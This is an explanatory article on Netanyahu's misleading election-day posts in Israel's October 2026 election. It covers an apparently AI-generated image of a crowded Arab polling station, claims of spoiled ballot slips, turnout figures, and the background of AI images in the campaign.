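# Netanyahu's Misleading Posts on Israel's Election Day, October 2026

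## The 2026 election and AI images in Netanyahu's campaign

Israel held a general election on 27 October 2026. That day, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu shared two reports on X by Channel 14, a television channel widely seen as sympathetic to him. One claimed unusual crowding at polling stations in Arab towns and carried an AI-generated image. The other claimed that somebody was spoiling the ballot slips of right-wing parties. FakeReporter, an Israeli non-governmental organisation that tracks online disinformation and fake accounts, described both posts as false or misleading in a report published the next day.

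The posts fitted Netanyahu's campaign. For months he had argued, often with AI-made pictures, that his rivals could govern only with the help of Arab parties, and the polls made that argument plausible.

### The parties and the polls

Netanyahu led Likud, the main party of the right. His chief challenger was Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief of staff who led the Yashar party. Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid, both former prime ministers, were running together after Bennett announced the alliance in the spring, and their party, B'Yachad ("Together"), was third in the polls. Yair Golan's Democrats also wanted Netanyahu out of office, as did Avigdor Liberman of Yisrael Beiteinu, although he is on the right. Netanyahu's allies included Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich of the Religious Zionist Party and National Security Minister Itamar Ben-Gvir, who leads the far-right Otzma Yehudit. The Arab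 parties, which pollsters count separately from both camps, were Ra'am, an Islamist party led by Mansour Abbas, and the Joint List, an alliance of mainly Arab parties whose lawmakers include Ahmad Tibi.

A government needs 61 of the 120 seats in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Neither camp reached 61 in any of the final polls by three television networks, published four days before the vote (Yonatan, 2026, *Final Israel election polls put Eisenkot's Yashar ahead of Likud*).

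| Projected seats | Kan 11 | Channel 12 | Channel 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yashar (Eisenkot) | 22 | 23 | 22 |
| Likud (Netanyahu) | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| B'Yachad (Bennett) | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| All parties of the opposition bloc | 52 | 56 | 54 |
| All parties of Netanyahu's bloc | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Arab parties | 14 | 14 | 16 |

(The four seats missing from the Kan 11 column went to the Reservists-Economic Party, which belonged to neither bloc.)

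*2026 Israeli Elections* (Saltan, 2026) collects all ten final polls, from eight companies. Eight of the polls gave Netanyahu's coalition between 48 and 52 seats. The pollster Sharon gave it 59, and only Filber, at 62, gave it a majority. Small parties added to the uncertainty, because a party with less than 3.25% of the valid votes gets no seats, and at least two parties were polling close to that threshold.

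Nine of the ten polls gave the Arab parties 14 seats, and the tenth gave them 16. In the Channel 12 survey, the opposition had 56 seats without them and 70 with them. According to Israel National News' *Final poll* (2026), opposition voters largely preferred a minority government that relied on Ra'am. Yonatan cautioned, however, that the Arab parties might not lend their votes.

Ra'am had already joined the coalition government that Bennett and Lapid formed in 2021. Support among Jewish Israelis for including Arab parties in the governing coalition has fallen since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Forward's *Netanyahu deploys AI videos as political weapon* cites a survey in which 27% of them supported it, down from about 36% before the attack, and 72% opposed it. Bennett now promised not to rely on the Arab parties because they "are not Zionist". Abbas has said that Netanyahu also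 courted him in 2021, which Netanyahu denies.

Likud campaigned hard on this weakness, with billboards that read "The Right or Palestine" beside the faces of Arab politicians. Turnout in Arab towns also mattered, because higher turnout was likely to win the Arab parties more seats and make it harder for Netanyahu's bloc to reach 61 seats.

### Voting with paper slips

Israelis vote by putting a party's paper ballot slip in an envelope. Each party has its own slip, printed with the party's letters. Damage to a slip therefore hurts only that party, so any story about spoiled slips has partisan implications. The Central Elections Committee, chaired in 2026 by Supreme Court Justice Noam Sohlberg, runs the election and approves the results.

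Soldiers, police officers, prisoners, hospital patients, polling-station staff and several other groups vote in what Israelis call double envelopes, which take longer to count. Saltan cites estimates of 600,000 to 650,000 such voters, worth 15 or 16 seats. The exit polls, due at 10 p.m., do not sample them directly, and he did not expect a near-final count before Thursday night, two days after the vote. The gap between the two blocs was smaller than those 15 or 16 seats in all three television polls, so rumours could spread while the outcome was still uncertain.

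### Channel 14

The Mirilashvili family owns Channel 14. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *As Israeli election nears, campaign turns ugly* (2026), calls the channel pro-Netanyahu, and Ettinger (2026) writes in *Ben-Gvir’s secret online army?* that it generally takes a pro-Netanyahu line. Lerner (2024) is more critical in *The Patriots effect*, a fellowship paper for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, and labels the channel's show "The Patriots" as "propaganda in prime time".

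In May, The Seventh Eye (2026), a publication that monitors the Israeli media, listed eleven false or illegitimate narratives that it expected in the campaign. It then used a system that combines AI and human analysis to check the evening broadcasts of five channels in June and July for these narratives. More than half of all the instances came from Channel 14. This figure measures slant as well as falsehood, because the list mixes claims that anyone can check with opinions that the publication considers illegitimate, such as the view that Netanyahu's trial should wait.

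Two entries on that list bear directly on what happened on election day: laying the groundwork for calling the election stolen if the results disappointed a particular camp, and portraying polling stations in Arab areas as especially prone to fraud. In June and July, The Seventh Eye found the claim about Arab areas only on i24, a rival channel, where the lawmaker Zvi Sukkot alleged years of fraud at Arab polling stations. The Seventh Eye responded that past investigations have found no such pattern peculiar to Arab areas. Channel 14 may have broadcast the claim in October, but it had not been repeating it in prime time all summer.

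### FakeReporter and the charge of bias

Achiya Schatz co-founded FakeReporter in 2020. He had been the spokesman of Breaking the Silence, which publishes anonymous testimony by Israeli soldiers about misconduct in the West Bank and Gaza. Netanyahu has publicly criticised that group. According to the New Israel Fund's *Learnings from our event with Fake Reporter*, the project began after a far-right mob attacked Schatz while he was live-streaming the Balfour protests outside Netanyahu's official residence, and the police response convinced him that officers could not handle online threats. Three groups supported by the New Israel Fund set up FakeReporter. It then became an independent charity with seed money from the fund, which also distributes a grant to it from the Sigrid Rausing Trust's *FakeReporter* programme.

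Michigan Public's *Is it true or not?* (2023) reported that the group had about 15 staff and more than 3,000 volunteers, most of whom joined after the war in Gaza began. When volunteers flag a suspicious picture or video, trained staff look for its origin, examine it forensically, publish what they find and report the post to the platform.

During the 2026 campaign, much of FakeReporter's output concerned foreign governments. In August, *Fake Israelis, real danger* (Feuer, 2026) presented a report by FakeReporter and the Brandeis Institute on networks of fake profiles run from abroad. The report identified Iran, Russia and Qatar as the main culprits. The same month, *Israel unprepared for foreign interference in election campaign, experts warn* (Ifrah, 2026) described an X account named "Daniel Omer" that had posted a picture of Netanyahu and his wife among menacing soldiers. The caption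 wished them the same fate as the Ceaușescus, the Romanian ruling couple shot in 1989. Netanyahu's supporters shared the post as proof of incitement against him. FakeReporter concluded that the account appeared to belong to an Iranian influence operation.

In September, FakeReporter published an investigation of more than 100 social media accounts that used AI-generated profile pictures, posed as ordinary Israelis, praised Ben-Gvir and attacked his competitors. It linked the accounts to the office of his campaign manager. Ben-Gvir denied it. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Itamar Ben-Gvir allegedly linked to bot army attacking his political rivals*, his office called it "the same FakeReporter of the radical left" and accused its backers of drawing on "an army of foreign money". The office offered no evidence, and the newspaper printed no response from FakeReporter to the charge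 of bias.

The charge has some basis, since FakeReporter grew out of left-wing activism and protests against Netanyahu, and both the New Israel Fund and the Sigrid Rausing Trust are based outside Israel. But the September network attacked Smotrich, the right-wing candidate Ofer Winter and Channel 14 itself, all of whom a left-wing partisan would have little reason to protect. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Fake X accounts targeting People of Israel leader Ofer Winter removed*, X also took down about 100 fake accounts that FakeReporter had caught attacking Winter, and more than half of their posts had appeared within a single hour. Readers who distrust FakeReporter's politics can still check that kind of evidence, and it is fair to judge its report on election day the same way.

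By October, Schatz was describing allegations of treason inside the security services and false stories about Arab citizens as the most widely shared conspiracy stories of the campaign. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported this in a summary of his interview with the Reuters Institute, published before the polls closed.

### Masks, hugs and a likeness

Liberman posted an AI picture of Mansour Abbas before Netanyahu did. In February, he shared one of Netanyahu and Abbas holding hands in front of heart-shaped flowers, with Valentine's greetings. Netanyahu responded with a genuine photograph of Liberman meeting Abbas, calling Liberman's picture "doctored" and his own "real, unedited".

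Two months later he used the same device against Bennett and Lapid. On 29 April, shortly after the two men announced their joint run, Netanyahu posted an AI-generated video on X in which they embrace and then peel off their faces to reveal those of Tibi and Abbas. He captioned it "Taking off the masks". The video passed a million views, and many users called it racist. The New Arab's *Israel PM Netanyahu posts AI video of political rivals transforming into Palestinians* (2026) also reports that X users added a correction through Community Notes. It stated that Netanyahu had been the first to propose that Abbas join a government, and did not address the footage itself.

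Viewers could tell without a label that the video was artificial, because it showed a face coming off. Arik Rudnitzky of the Israel Democracy Institute thought its realism still affected them. "It looks real, it goes straight to the back of your mind," he told The Forward. He also thought that the target was Bennett, and that such clips were not meant to delegitimise Arab voters. That interpretation fits the campaign in the spring better than it fits election day.

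Earlier in the year, Likud's X account posted a picture showing Bennett and Arab leaders raising their clasped hands in celebration. Politicians often strike this pose, and no viewer could have ruled out the scene just by looking at the picture. Bennett called it a "malicious forgery" and went to the police. The Forward describes the image as doctored but does not say whether AI was used.

By July Eisenkot had become Netanyahu's main rival. On the night of Monday 20 July, Netanyahu and Likud published an AI-generated video in which Eisenkot runs with open arms towards a young man in a shirt that reads "Israeli unity", then swerves at the last moment and hugs Abbas. Many viewers thought they recognised the young man as Eisenkot's son Gal, a reservist who died in a tunnel explosion in Gaza in December 2023 and whose funeral Netanyahu attended. Einav Zangauker, whose son Hamas held hostage for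 738 days, wrote that she had at first imagined Gal running towards his father. Limor Livnat, a former Likud minister, wrote "How low can you go?", one of several reactions collected in Ynet's *Netanyahu AI video sparks outrage over figure resembling Eisenkot’s fallen son*.

Netanyahu's team denied that the clip, which names nobody, had any connection with Gal Eisenkot. Likud then released a second version that replaced the young man with a woman. Netanyahu did not apologise. In the caption, he complained that "extremists online" were spreading "false conspiracy theories", and repeated that Eisenkot "has no government without the Arab parties and Yair Golan". Yashar replied with genuine clips of Likud politicians praising Abbas, according to i24NEWS's *Netanyahu accused of mocking Eisenkot's slain son in AI-generated campaign ad* (2026).

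Here, too, viewers could tell that the scene was invented, and none of the critics took it for real footage. But they could not settle whom the figure was supposed to be. AI made that question harder because a generated young man can look like somebody's dead son without officially depicting anyone, whereas an actor has his own name and face.

### How much of the campaign was artificial

A week after that dispute, the Open University of Israel began counting AI content posted by politicians and parties. Its project, "This is AI", scans their Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and X accounts. It looks first for a notice from the poster, which the Central Elections Committee required for certain AI content, then for a platform label or a watermark from the generating system. If it finds none of these, it runs detection software and people review the result. Bright Data, an Israeli company, supplied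 the tools for collecting posts.

Calcalist's *1,097 AI posts and counting* reported the first totals. Between 28 July and mid-August, politicians and parties published 8,611 posts, of which 1,097, or 12.7%, contained something made or altered with AI. Likud accounted for 773 of them, about 70%. The Democrats had 56, Yisrael Beiteinu 55, Yashar 38, and Bennett and Lapid's party and Otzma Yehudit 30 each. Every party of any size used AI, but Likud published more than twice as many of these posts as all the others together. This was partly because Likud was about to hold primaries, and candidates with little money were promoting themselves. One lawmaker, Ariel Kallner, published 179 of the posts.

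Netanyahu posted 20 of the AI items, which made up 16% of his posts in the period. Some were unremarkable, such as a picture for the anniversary of the Abraham Accords and an AI-edited photograph of him with a podcast host. Another was an Instagram video with excerpts from a Channel 14 interview with a man from Gaza. The interview was authentic, but the threatening graphics around it were partly AI-made, so viewers could not simply classify the video as real or fake. Anat Ben-David, who leads the project, told Calcalist that most of the AI content mixed authentic and AI-made material in this way.

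The share of posts with AI content grew. By election day, it was almost 15% of more than 50,000 posts, according to Open University figures reported in *Inside the world’s first ‘AI election’* (Kennedy, 2026). The share was just under a third for Likud and more than a quarter for Netanyahu himself. Kennedy calls all of this "deepfakes", which is too strong if the researchers kept to their August method of counting anything with an AI component, even a poster or a jingle.

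One video Kennedy found on Netanyahu's X feed shows him and Donald Trump laughing helplessly side by side, then cuts to real bombs falling on Iran. Another post shows Eisenkot carrying a baby with the face of Mansour Abbas. The baby is plainly a joke, but Kennedy found it hard to tell what was real in many of the other posts she looked at.

Eisenkot's side also used AI images, some just as lurid. For Netanyahu's 77th birthday, on 21 October, Eisenkot posted a video on X in which an AI-generated Hamas fighter in a tunnel sends good wishes to the man "who has been protecting us for 20 years". An AI-generated Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, then promises a bomb as a present.

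Four days later, on Sunday 25 October, Netanyahu posted an AI-generated image on Instagram of a mushroom cloud over a crowded city that looked like Tel Aviv. The vote was two days away. The text warned of "existential danger" from Iran and asked the public to put its disputes aside. The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu shares AI-generated image of nuclear explosion in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Golan asked for someone to keep the prime minister away from social media, and that Eisenkot called him "hysterical". No Israeli could have mistaken the image for news, however realistic it looked, because they knew Tel Aviv had not been destroyed. Voters could not check a picture of a crowded polling station in another town the same way.

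## The image of a crowded polling station in an Arab town

On election day, Netanyahu repeatedly warned his supporters on X that Arab citizens were voting in large numbers. In one post he shared a Channel 14 report of "unusual crowding at polling stations in the Arab sector" ("the Arab sector" is a common Hebrew term for Israel's Arab citizens and their towns). The report came with a picture of a crowd of voters at a polling station in Sakhnin, an Arab town in the Galilee. FakeReporter's researchers concluded that the picture was AI-generated. The news site Ynet published their finding the next day in Kahan's article (קאהאן, 2026), *תורים שלא היו, פתקים שלא הושחתו* ("Queues that never were, slips that nobody spoiled").

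The warning was partly true, though the picture was not evidence for it. Turnout in several Arab cities was well above its 2022 level, and voters there stood in long queues.

### The posts of 27 October

*Netanyahu sounds 'emergency' as Israel election turnout highest in 50 years* (Cook, 2026), published at about 2 p.m. Israeli time, already quoted Netanyahu's claim that "huge lines" had formed at polling stations in mainly Arab areas. He complained that right-wing voters had not turned up, and warned them that if they stayed away they would get "a government of the Muslim Brotherhood", the Sunni Islamist movement.

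Open Magazine's *Netanyahu urges Likud voters to turn out* (2026) gives a fuller text of several posts. In one, which began "Huge lines at polling stations in the Arab sector", Netanyahu predicted "a government of Mansour Abbas and Ahmed Tibi" unless the right woke up. He asked readers to call their families and friends, go with them to the polling stations and vote "Machal", the letters on Likud's ballot slip. In another post he named Rahat, a mainly Bedouin city in the south: "This is what's happening today in Rahat." In yet another he wrote that buses were on their way to the polling stations while "the right-wing strongholds are not waking up".

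The post that drew the most press attention, also online by about 2 p.m., opened with "This is an emergency call!" and said the future of "our Jewish state" was at stake. The Jerusalem Post's *Arab voter turnout surges past 2022 figures as haredi strongholds lag behind* (2026) gives its central claim in English, that turnout in the Arab sector was "higher-than-usual" while few right-wing voters were going to the polls. *Netanyahu warns of high Arab voter turnout*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu, quotes another emergency appeal, lighter in tone: "Today, no one stays home. No beach, no barbecue." In that post, Netanyahu presented the choice as one between a strong right-wing government and a left-wing one that depended on the Arab parties.

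In these messages, Netanyahu treated voting by Arab citizens as an emergency in itself. His appeal did not depend on any allegation of wrongdoing, although he made such allegations elsewhere that day.

It is not certain which words Netanyahu put above the Channel 14 report. The post about "huge lines" fits the report's subject best. If that was the one, the picture was probably up by early afternoon, about eight hours before the polls were due to close. But in the version that Ynet reproduced, the emergency call also ended in a link, and its text would suit a report about Arab turnout too.

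### Sakhnin or Rahat

By 4:47 p.m. the Joint List had publicly accused Netanyahu of using a fabricated picture, according to Middle East Monitor's *Arab alliance accuses Netanyahu of using fake image to exaggerate voter turnout* (2026). The accusation seems to concern a different town from Sakhnin. EconoTimes' *Joint List Says Netanyahu Used AI-Generated Image to Portray Arab Turnout* (2026), summarising an Anadolu report, says Netanyahu described the image as a crowd outside a polling station in Rahat. Rahat is in the Negev desert, roughly 160 kilometres from Sakhnin, which is in the Galilee.

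Netanyahu probably published two posts. Open Magazine quoted his sentence about Rahat separately from the one about "huge lines". FakeReporter described a shared Channel 14 report, while EconoTimes described a caption in Netanyahu's own words and did not mention the channel.

It is less clear whether there were also two pictures. Netanyahu may have used the same picture of a crowd twice under different place names, or Anadolu may have attached the sentence about Rahat to a picture from a neighbouring post. Ya Libnan's *Netanyahu warns of Arab voter surge in Israel’s election* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, describes only one image, which Netanyahu "said showed Arabs, including women in niqabs, waiting to vote", and does not name a town.

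If there was only one picture, FakeReporter's conclusion that it was AI-generated applies whatever the caption said. If there were two, that conclusion applies only to the one from Sakhnin, and the case against the one from Rahat depends mainly on the word of the Joint List, a rival party in the election. Rahat had real queues that day, so someone could have taken a genuine photograph of one there.

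### The evidence that AI made the picture

FakeReporter called the Sakhnin picture completely fake. Kahan reports this conclusion but not the evidence behind it, such as a visible error in the crowd, a watermark, or a comparison with the real polling station. Readers therefore have to trust the investigators more than they did with the fake accounts FakeReporter exposed before the election, where the timing of the posts was itself evidence.

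Two days after the vote, Sky News Arabia's *نتنياهو يستخدم "صورا مزيفة" للتحذير من إقبال الناخبين العرب* (2026) ("Netanyahu uses 'fake pictures' to warn of Arab turnout") reported that a second investigation, by the BBC, had found that Netanyahu used fake pictures to warn of heavy voting for the Arab parties. The channel filed the story under Sakhnin, so the BBC very likely examined the same picture as FakeReporter. The plural in the headline could also mean there was a second fake, though headlines are often imprecise. The BBC's finding should be especially persuasive to Israelis who distrust FakeReporter's politics.

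Neither finding shows who generated the picture, which accompanied the Channel 14 report that Netanyahu shared. Someone at the channel may have made it, or the channel may have taken it from a social media user who had. It is also unknown whether Netanyahu realised that it was artificial. By contrast, he and Likud published his earlier AI videos of Bennett, Lapid and Eisenkot as their own campaign material. The EconoTimes headline says that he "used" an AI-generated image, which is accurate if "used" is not taken to mean "made".

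The Sakhnin picture purported to show particular people at a particular place on election day, and a viewer who took it at face value would have believed it was a photograph of a real crowd. A news outlet can illustrate a story with an AI picture without deceiving anyone. EconoTimes ran an AI-generated portrait of Netanyahu with its report on the Joint List's accusation, and the caption, partly in Korean, identifies it as an AI illustration.

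### How far the post spread

The post received more than 2 million views, Kahan reports, which is most of the views FakeReporter counted for all the misleading material in its report. That is about twice as many as Netanyahu's "masks" video of Bennett and Lapid had when the press wrote about it in the spring. Coalition members of the Knesset, including Almog Cohen, shared the post, as did media figures such as Yinon Magal, a presenter on Channel 14, the channel whose report Netanyahu had posted.

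Views are the number of times a platform says it displayed a post. One person can account for several, and many of those who saw this post will have been opponents, journalists or people abroad with no vote in Israel. The figure also dates from the day after the election, so it includes views from after the polls closed. It shows that the post was prominent, but not how many right-wing voters saw the crowd in time to act on it.

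The picture also reached readers who never saw the post. Reuters mentioned it on election day and attributed the description to Netanyahu, but did not say the image might be artificial. Ya Libnan, a Lebanese news site, was still carrying that version on 28 October, the day FakeReporter published its finding.

### Were the queues real?

The Jerusalem Post lists reports of polling delays in Rahat, Tel Sheva, Laqiya, Segev Shalom, Kafr Kara, Tamra and Tira, and says that there were others. It does not name Sakhnin. Sami Abu Shehadeh, who leads the Arab party Balad, did not dispute the long lines. He wrote on X that they should bring "pride and joy" to anyone who believed in democracy.

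A queue is a poor measure of turnout, however, because it can grow when officials are slow as well as when many people come. On election day, the Association for Civil Rights in Israel warned that somebody might be deliberately obstructing the vote in several Arab towns, citing long lines and unusually slow processing. It asked the Central Elections Committee to send inspectors. In Segev Shalom, police and Border Police officers reportedly kept about 200 people outside a polling station compound while relatively few voters were inside.

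If those reports were right, some of the lines that Netanyahu presented as a threat to the right were slowing Arab voting. Right-wing readers could not have learned this from his posts. Even a genuine photograph of the queue in Segev Shalom could have misled them about how many people had voted.

### Turnout in Arab and Jewish towns

The claim of higher-than-usual Arab turnout holds up better than the picture. The Jerusalem Post compared turnout at 6 p.m., four hours before the polls were due to close, with the final figures for the 2022 election:

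| City | 6 p.m., 2026 | Final, 2022 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kafr Qasim (Arab) | 73.9% | 70.31% | +3.59 |
| Rahat (Arab) | 72.2% | 59.54% | +12.66 |
| Nazareth (Arab) | 58.4% | 55.75% | +2.65 |
| Umm al-Fahm (Arab) | 56.1% | 51.33% | +4.77 |
| Elad (ultra-Orthodox) | 71.2% | 85.77% | −14.57 |
| Modi'in Illit (ultra-Orthodox) | 69.8% | 84.51% | −14.71 |
| Jerusalem (mixed) | 66.7% | 63.37% | +3.33 |
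| Bnei Brak (ultra-Orthodox) | 64.3% | 77.27% | −12.97 |

All four Arab cities had already passed their final totals from the previous election. Rahat, the city Netanyahu singled out, had the largest rise by far. He could have used these numbers instead of a picture to make his point about Arab turnout, but they did not yet exist when he began posting.

Netanyahu's posts singled out rising Arab turnout, but turnout was rising almost everywhere. By noon more than 2.3 million Israelis had voted, more than by that hour in any election since 1977, according to Ynet figures that Cook cites. About 30% of eligible soldiers had voted by 10 a.m., up from 25.7% by that time in the previous election. National turnout was 44.9% at 2 p.m., compared with 38.9% in 2022, and reached 55.7% by 4 p.m. Arab citizens make up about 21% of the population and have traditionally voted at lower rates than Jewish Israelis,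 so they could not have produced a national rise of that size by themselves.

His other factual claim, that right-wing voters were staying at home, has much less support. Nobody could know on the day how many Likud voters had turned out, because turnout is reported by place, not by party. The strongest evidence for his claim is the shortfall in the three ultra-Orthodox cities, whose residents mostly vote for religious parties allied with him. But the table compares turnout at 6 p.m. with turnout for a full day. National turnout rose by almost 11 points between 2 and 4 p.m., and Bnei Brak still had four hours to close a 13-point gap. The 6 p.m. figures are compatible with either a weak ultra-Orthodox turnout or an ordinary one in which many people vote in the evening.

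Netanyahu's allies made the same claim. Ben-Gvir called Arab turnout "crazy", and Smotrich's party said he had suspended campaigning to hold an emergency meeting about it.

Ahmad Tibi gave a different account in a video, saying that turnout in Arab towns was higher than in the past but still far below turnout in Jewish towns. He made the statement before the 6 p.m. figures came out. It was already public shortly after 5 p.m., when the Turkish site Haberler published *Ortak Liste, Netanyahu'yu yapay zekayla üretilmiş sahte görsel paylaşmakla suçladı* (2026) ("Joint List accuses Netanyahu of sharing a fake AI-generated image").

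Those figures partly support Tibi. At 6 p.m., turnout in Nazareth and Umm al-Fahm, two of the best-known Arab cities in Israel, was only roughly what national turnout had been at 4 p.m. But turnout in Kafr Qasim and Rahat was higher than in Jerusalem or any of the three ultra-Orthodox cities. Eight cities are too few to establish an average for either population, and The Jerusalem Post did not choose them for that purpose. Tibi was right that Arab turnout had risen, and probably right about the overall gap, but the gap did not exist everywhere.

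Tibi also had a reason to stress the difference. He wanted Arab turnout to look too low, so that more Arab citizens would vote before the polls closed and help narrow the gap, while Netanyahu wanted it to look alarmingly high so that the right would vote. The Joint List feared that its own supporters might see the crowd in the picture and conclude that the party did not need their votes.

Netanyahu's warning of "a government of the Arab parties" was less well founded than the turnout figures he attached it to. According to Anadolu, those parties had offered to support a government led by Eisenkot without joining it, in return for steps such as an end to home demolitions and action against crime. Eisenkot had not publicly accepted, and had earlier ruled out including them in his coalition. Arab lawmakers might well have held the deciding votes in the Knesset, which would have given them real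 influence, but Abbas and Tibi would still not have been running the government.

### Tibi's bus

Netanyahu also shared a photograph that day of Tibi standing beside a bus. Tibi had posted it several days before the election. EconoTimes reports that Netanyahu's post linked the bus to transporting voters and cited reports of long queues in Arab towns. The photograph therefore almost certainly accompanied the message that began "Buses are heading to the polling stations".

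The message used a genuine photograph of a real man, not an AI-generated image. Its present tense implied that the photograph showed a bus on its way to a polling station that afternoon, which was impossible because the picture had been taken days earlier. Buses may well have been taking Arab voters to the polls on election day, but this picture was no evidence of it. Detection software would not have flagged it, and only somebody who remembered or looked up Tibi's original post would have noticed the problem.

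### The warnings of 2015 and 2019

On the day of the March 2015 election, Netanyahu said in a Facebook video that the rule of the right was in danger, that Arab voters were heading to the polls in huge numbers, and that left-wing organisations were bringing them by bus. Likud won, after trailing in the final opinion polls. Days later, Netanyahu told representatives of the Arab community that he regretted the offence his words had caused. Israelis have since shortened the message to a catchphrase, "the Arabs are flocking to the polls".

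The Israeli press recognised the old warning at once in 2026. i24NEWS published *Netanyahu revives 'the Arabs are flocking' warning* (2026) while people were still voting, and Kahan titled his account of the Sakhnin picture "'The Arabs are flocking', the AI version". Witnesses told Reuters that cars with Likud flags in Jerusalem broadcast the Islamic call to prayer and messages urging people to vote because "Arabs are voting".

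Netanyahu's argument was nearly the same as it had been eleven years earlier. He said that the right was about to lose power, that Arabs were voting and buses were bringing them to the polls, and that his audience should therefore go and vote. But in 2026 he offered as proof an image of a crowd, which he attributed to a television report. In 2015 viewers had only his word, and they knew he was a candidate asking for their votes.

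False pictures of Arab voters are also older than image generators. During the September 2019 election, Netanyahu's son Yair retweeted a photograph that supposedly showed Arabs voting in high numbers. Middle East Eye's *Netanyahu's son posts Turkish election stock image claiming to show Arab voters* (2019) reported that social media users quickly recognised it as a stock image of Turkish voters in Istanbul. They could prove this because anyone could find the original and compare the two. A newly generated picture has no such original, so a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online, may return nothing. The search also returns nothing for a genuine photograph taken outside a polling station ten minutes ago.

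## The election-day claims of spoiled ballot slips and a stolen election

The second Channel 14 report that Netanyahu shared on election day claimed that somebody was spoiling the ballot slips of right-wing parties. It showed a photograph of a crumpled slip and asked the public to check that their slips were in order. According to Kahan, the post received hundreds of thousands of views, far fewer than the 2 million for the picture of the crowd in Sakhnin.

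Nothing suggests that AI made the photograph of the slip. According to Kahan, FakeReporter's researchers attributed only the Sakhnin picture to AI. Such a photograph wouldn't require AI, since anyone can crumple a slip and photograph it.

The claim went beyond what the photograph showed. One crumpled slip does not show who crumpled it or whether anyone had damaged others. To support its story, Channel 14 needed signs that slips were being damaged at many polling stations, particularly those of right-wing parties.

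### Which parties complained

Several parties did complain about their slips that morning. At 9:15 a.m., Israel National News' *Suspected election irregularities in Kiryat Ono* (2026) reported a complaint from Liberman's Yisrael Beiteinu that its slips were missing at a polling station in Kiryat Ono, a town near Tel Aviv.

The Yeshiva World's *BALLOT TAMPERING ALLEGATIONS* (2026) describes three more cases. The Reservists-Economic Party, led by Yoaz Hendel and Yaron Zelekha, told the Central Elections Committee that its slips were missing from some polling stations and that other slips had ink on them. Eisenkot's Yashar received reports that slips had disappeared, been damaged or been turned over inside the voting booths. It feared a coordinated effort and asked for frequent inspections. A polling station in Bnei Brak reportedly had no slips for the Haredi Public Party, an ultra-Orthodox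 list.

These four parties do not include Likud or the parties of Smotrich and Ben-Gvir. Yisrael Beiteinu is right-wing, but it opposed Netanyahu. Some Likud voters may well have found damaged slips too. But if these complaints did point to sabotage, its known victims were mostly parties competing with Netanyahu's camp, and his post would have given his followers the opposite impression.

Hendel went further and accused Likud of the tampering, which he said had followed a campaign of misinformation against his party. The Yeshiva World reports no evidence for this. Both his accusation and Channel 14's story were based on missing or damaged slips, but nobody knew who was responsible. Slips can also run out because officials are slow to restock them.

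### The committee's midday statement

At 12:24 p.m., Ynet published a response from the Central Elections Committee, which said that "as of now" it had no indications of systematic spoiling of ballot slips. The committee said it was dealing immediately with every individual case that reached it, and asked the public to rely on its official channels. It did not mention Netanyahu or Channel 14, and it may have been answering the opposition parties as much as them.

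Journalists made the committee's statement sound stronger than it was. Ynet left "systematic" out of its headline, which made the committee appear to rule out any spoiling. Kahan wrote the next day that a comprehensive check had found no evidence of systematic spoiling, but the committee had mentioned no such check at midday, more than nine hours before the polls closed. His title also goes too far in describing slips that nobody spoiled, because the committee had acknowledged that it was handling individual cases.

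On a stricter reading, people had probably damaged some slips, but the committee had so far seen no pattern. Even this seriously weakened Channel 14's report, which depended on one.

### What happens to a damaged slip

That evening the committee explained how officials should treat defective slips in the count. According to Baruch's *Central Elections Committee* (2026), a defect does not automatically disqualify a slip. Officials must count it if they can clearly identify the party the voter chose, and disqualify it only "if it cannot be deemed valid".

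An ink mark is more likely than a crease to invalidate a ballot slip. The Yeshiva World explains that an unusual mark can invalidate a slip if it could identify the voter, although not every marked slip is void. The rule protects ballot secrecy. Without it, someone who had paid for a vote could tell the voter to put a particular mark on the slip and then look for it during the count.

Voters who cannot find an undamaged slip for their party can ask the polling station officials for replacements. This solves most of the problem, but asking for one party's slips may reveal how a voter intends to vote, and some people will be reluctant to do that.

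To make a party lose a vote, a saboteur has to damage a slip in a way that the voter overlooks and officials later consider disqualifying. Crumpling a slip like the one in the photograph is unlikely to work, though a small pen mark has a better chance. The voter can see that a slip is crumpled and take another, and if the crumpled one goes into the envelope anyway, officials should count it as long as the party's letters are legible.

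Even so, a saboteur would need to make a great many such marks to affect a large party. Pre-election estimates for the double envelopes suggest that one seat took roughly 40,000 votes. Spoiling close to that many votes would have produced complaints across the country.

Small parties have more to fear from spoiled slips because they could fall below the 3.25% threshold. One of the final television polls gave Hendel's party four seats, close enough to the threshold for a few hundred slips to be a concern.

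Channel 14's advice to check the slips was therefore sensible and would have helped voters of any party. The problem was the reason given in the post, which told right-wing voters that somebody inside the polling station was working against them.

### "They're trying to steal the election"

After voting, Netanyahu made a much broader accusation. "They're trying to steal the election", he said, according to an AFP report in Naharnet, *Netanyahu says 'they're trying to steal the election', attacks Arab parties* (2026), published at 2:24 p.m. He based the accusation on a claim unrelated to ballot slips, that police in the south had arrested three senior Ra'am officials with envelopes full of cash. He added that the left and the Arab parties wanted "to bring an end to the Jewish state".

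He also issued a more careful written statement. The Jerusalem Post's *Police arrest three on suspicion of attempting election bribery* (2026) quotes him as referring to "three suspects" who had cash and "ballots for Mansour Abbas". He called for a formal investigation and urged Likud voters to answer "attempts to compromise the integrity of the elections" by voting. In his spoken remarks, he described the suspects as senior officials and alleged an attempt to steal the whole election.

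Netanyahu had made a similar claim on 15 September 2019, less than 36 hours before the polls opened. He said that the election was being "stolen" from him through fraud by Arab voters, and that the authorities were not investigating it properly. In *Netanyahu alleges ‘rampant’ Arab voter fraud scandal, but his claim is unfounded*, Magid (2019) reported an official's reply that Likud representatives had faced threats, but that those cases were not voter fraud. In 2026 Netanyahu could at least point to arrests the police had announced that morning.

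### The arrests in the Negev

Police arrested three men from the Segev Shalom area and Ar'ara in the Negev the night before the vote. *3 arrested in Negev election bribery probe as police seize cash* (Tamari, 2026) reports that officers searched their homes and found envelopes containing tens of thousands of shekels, together with ballot slips. Police suspected that the men meant to use the money to buy votes for Ra'am. They did not allege that the party's leadership was involved, and their statement did not support Netanyahu's description of the men as senior officials. Later reports call them activists, and one is a doctor.

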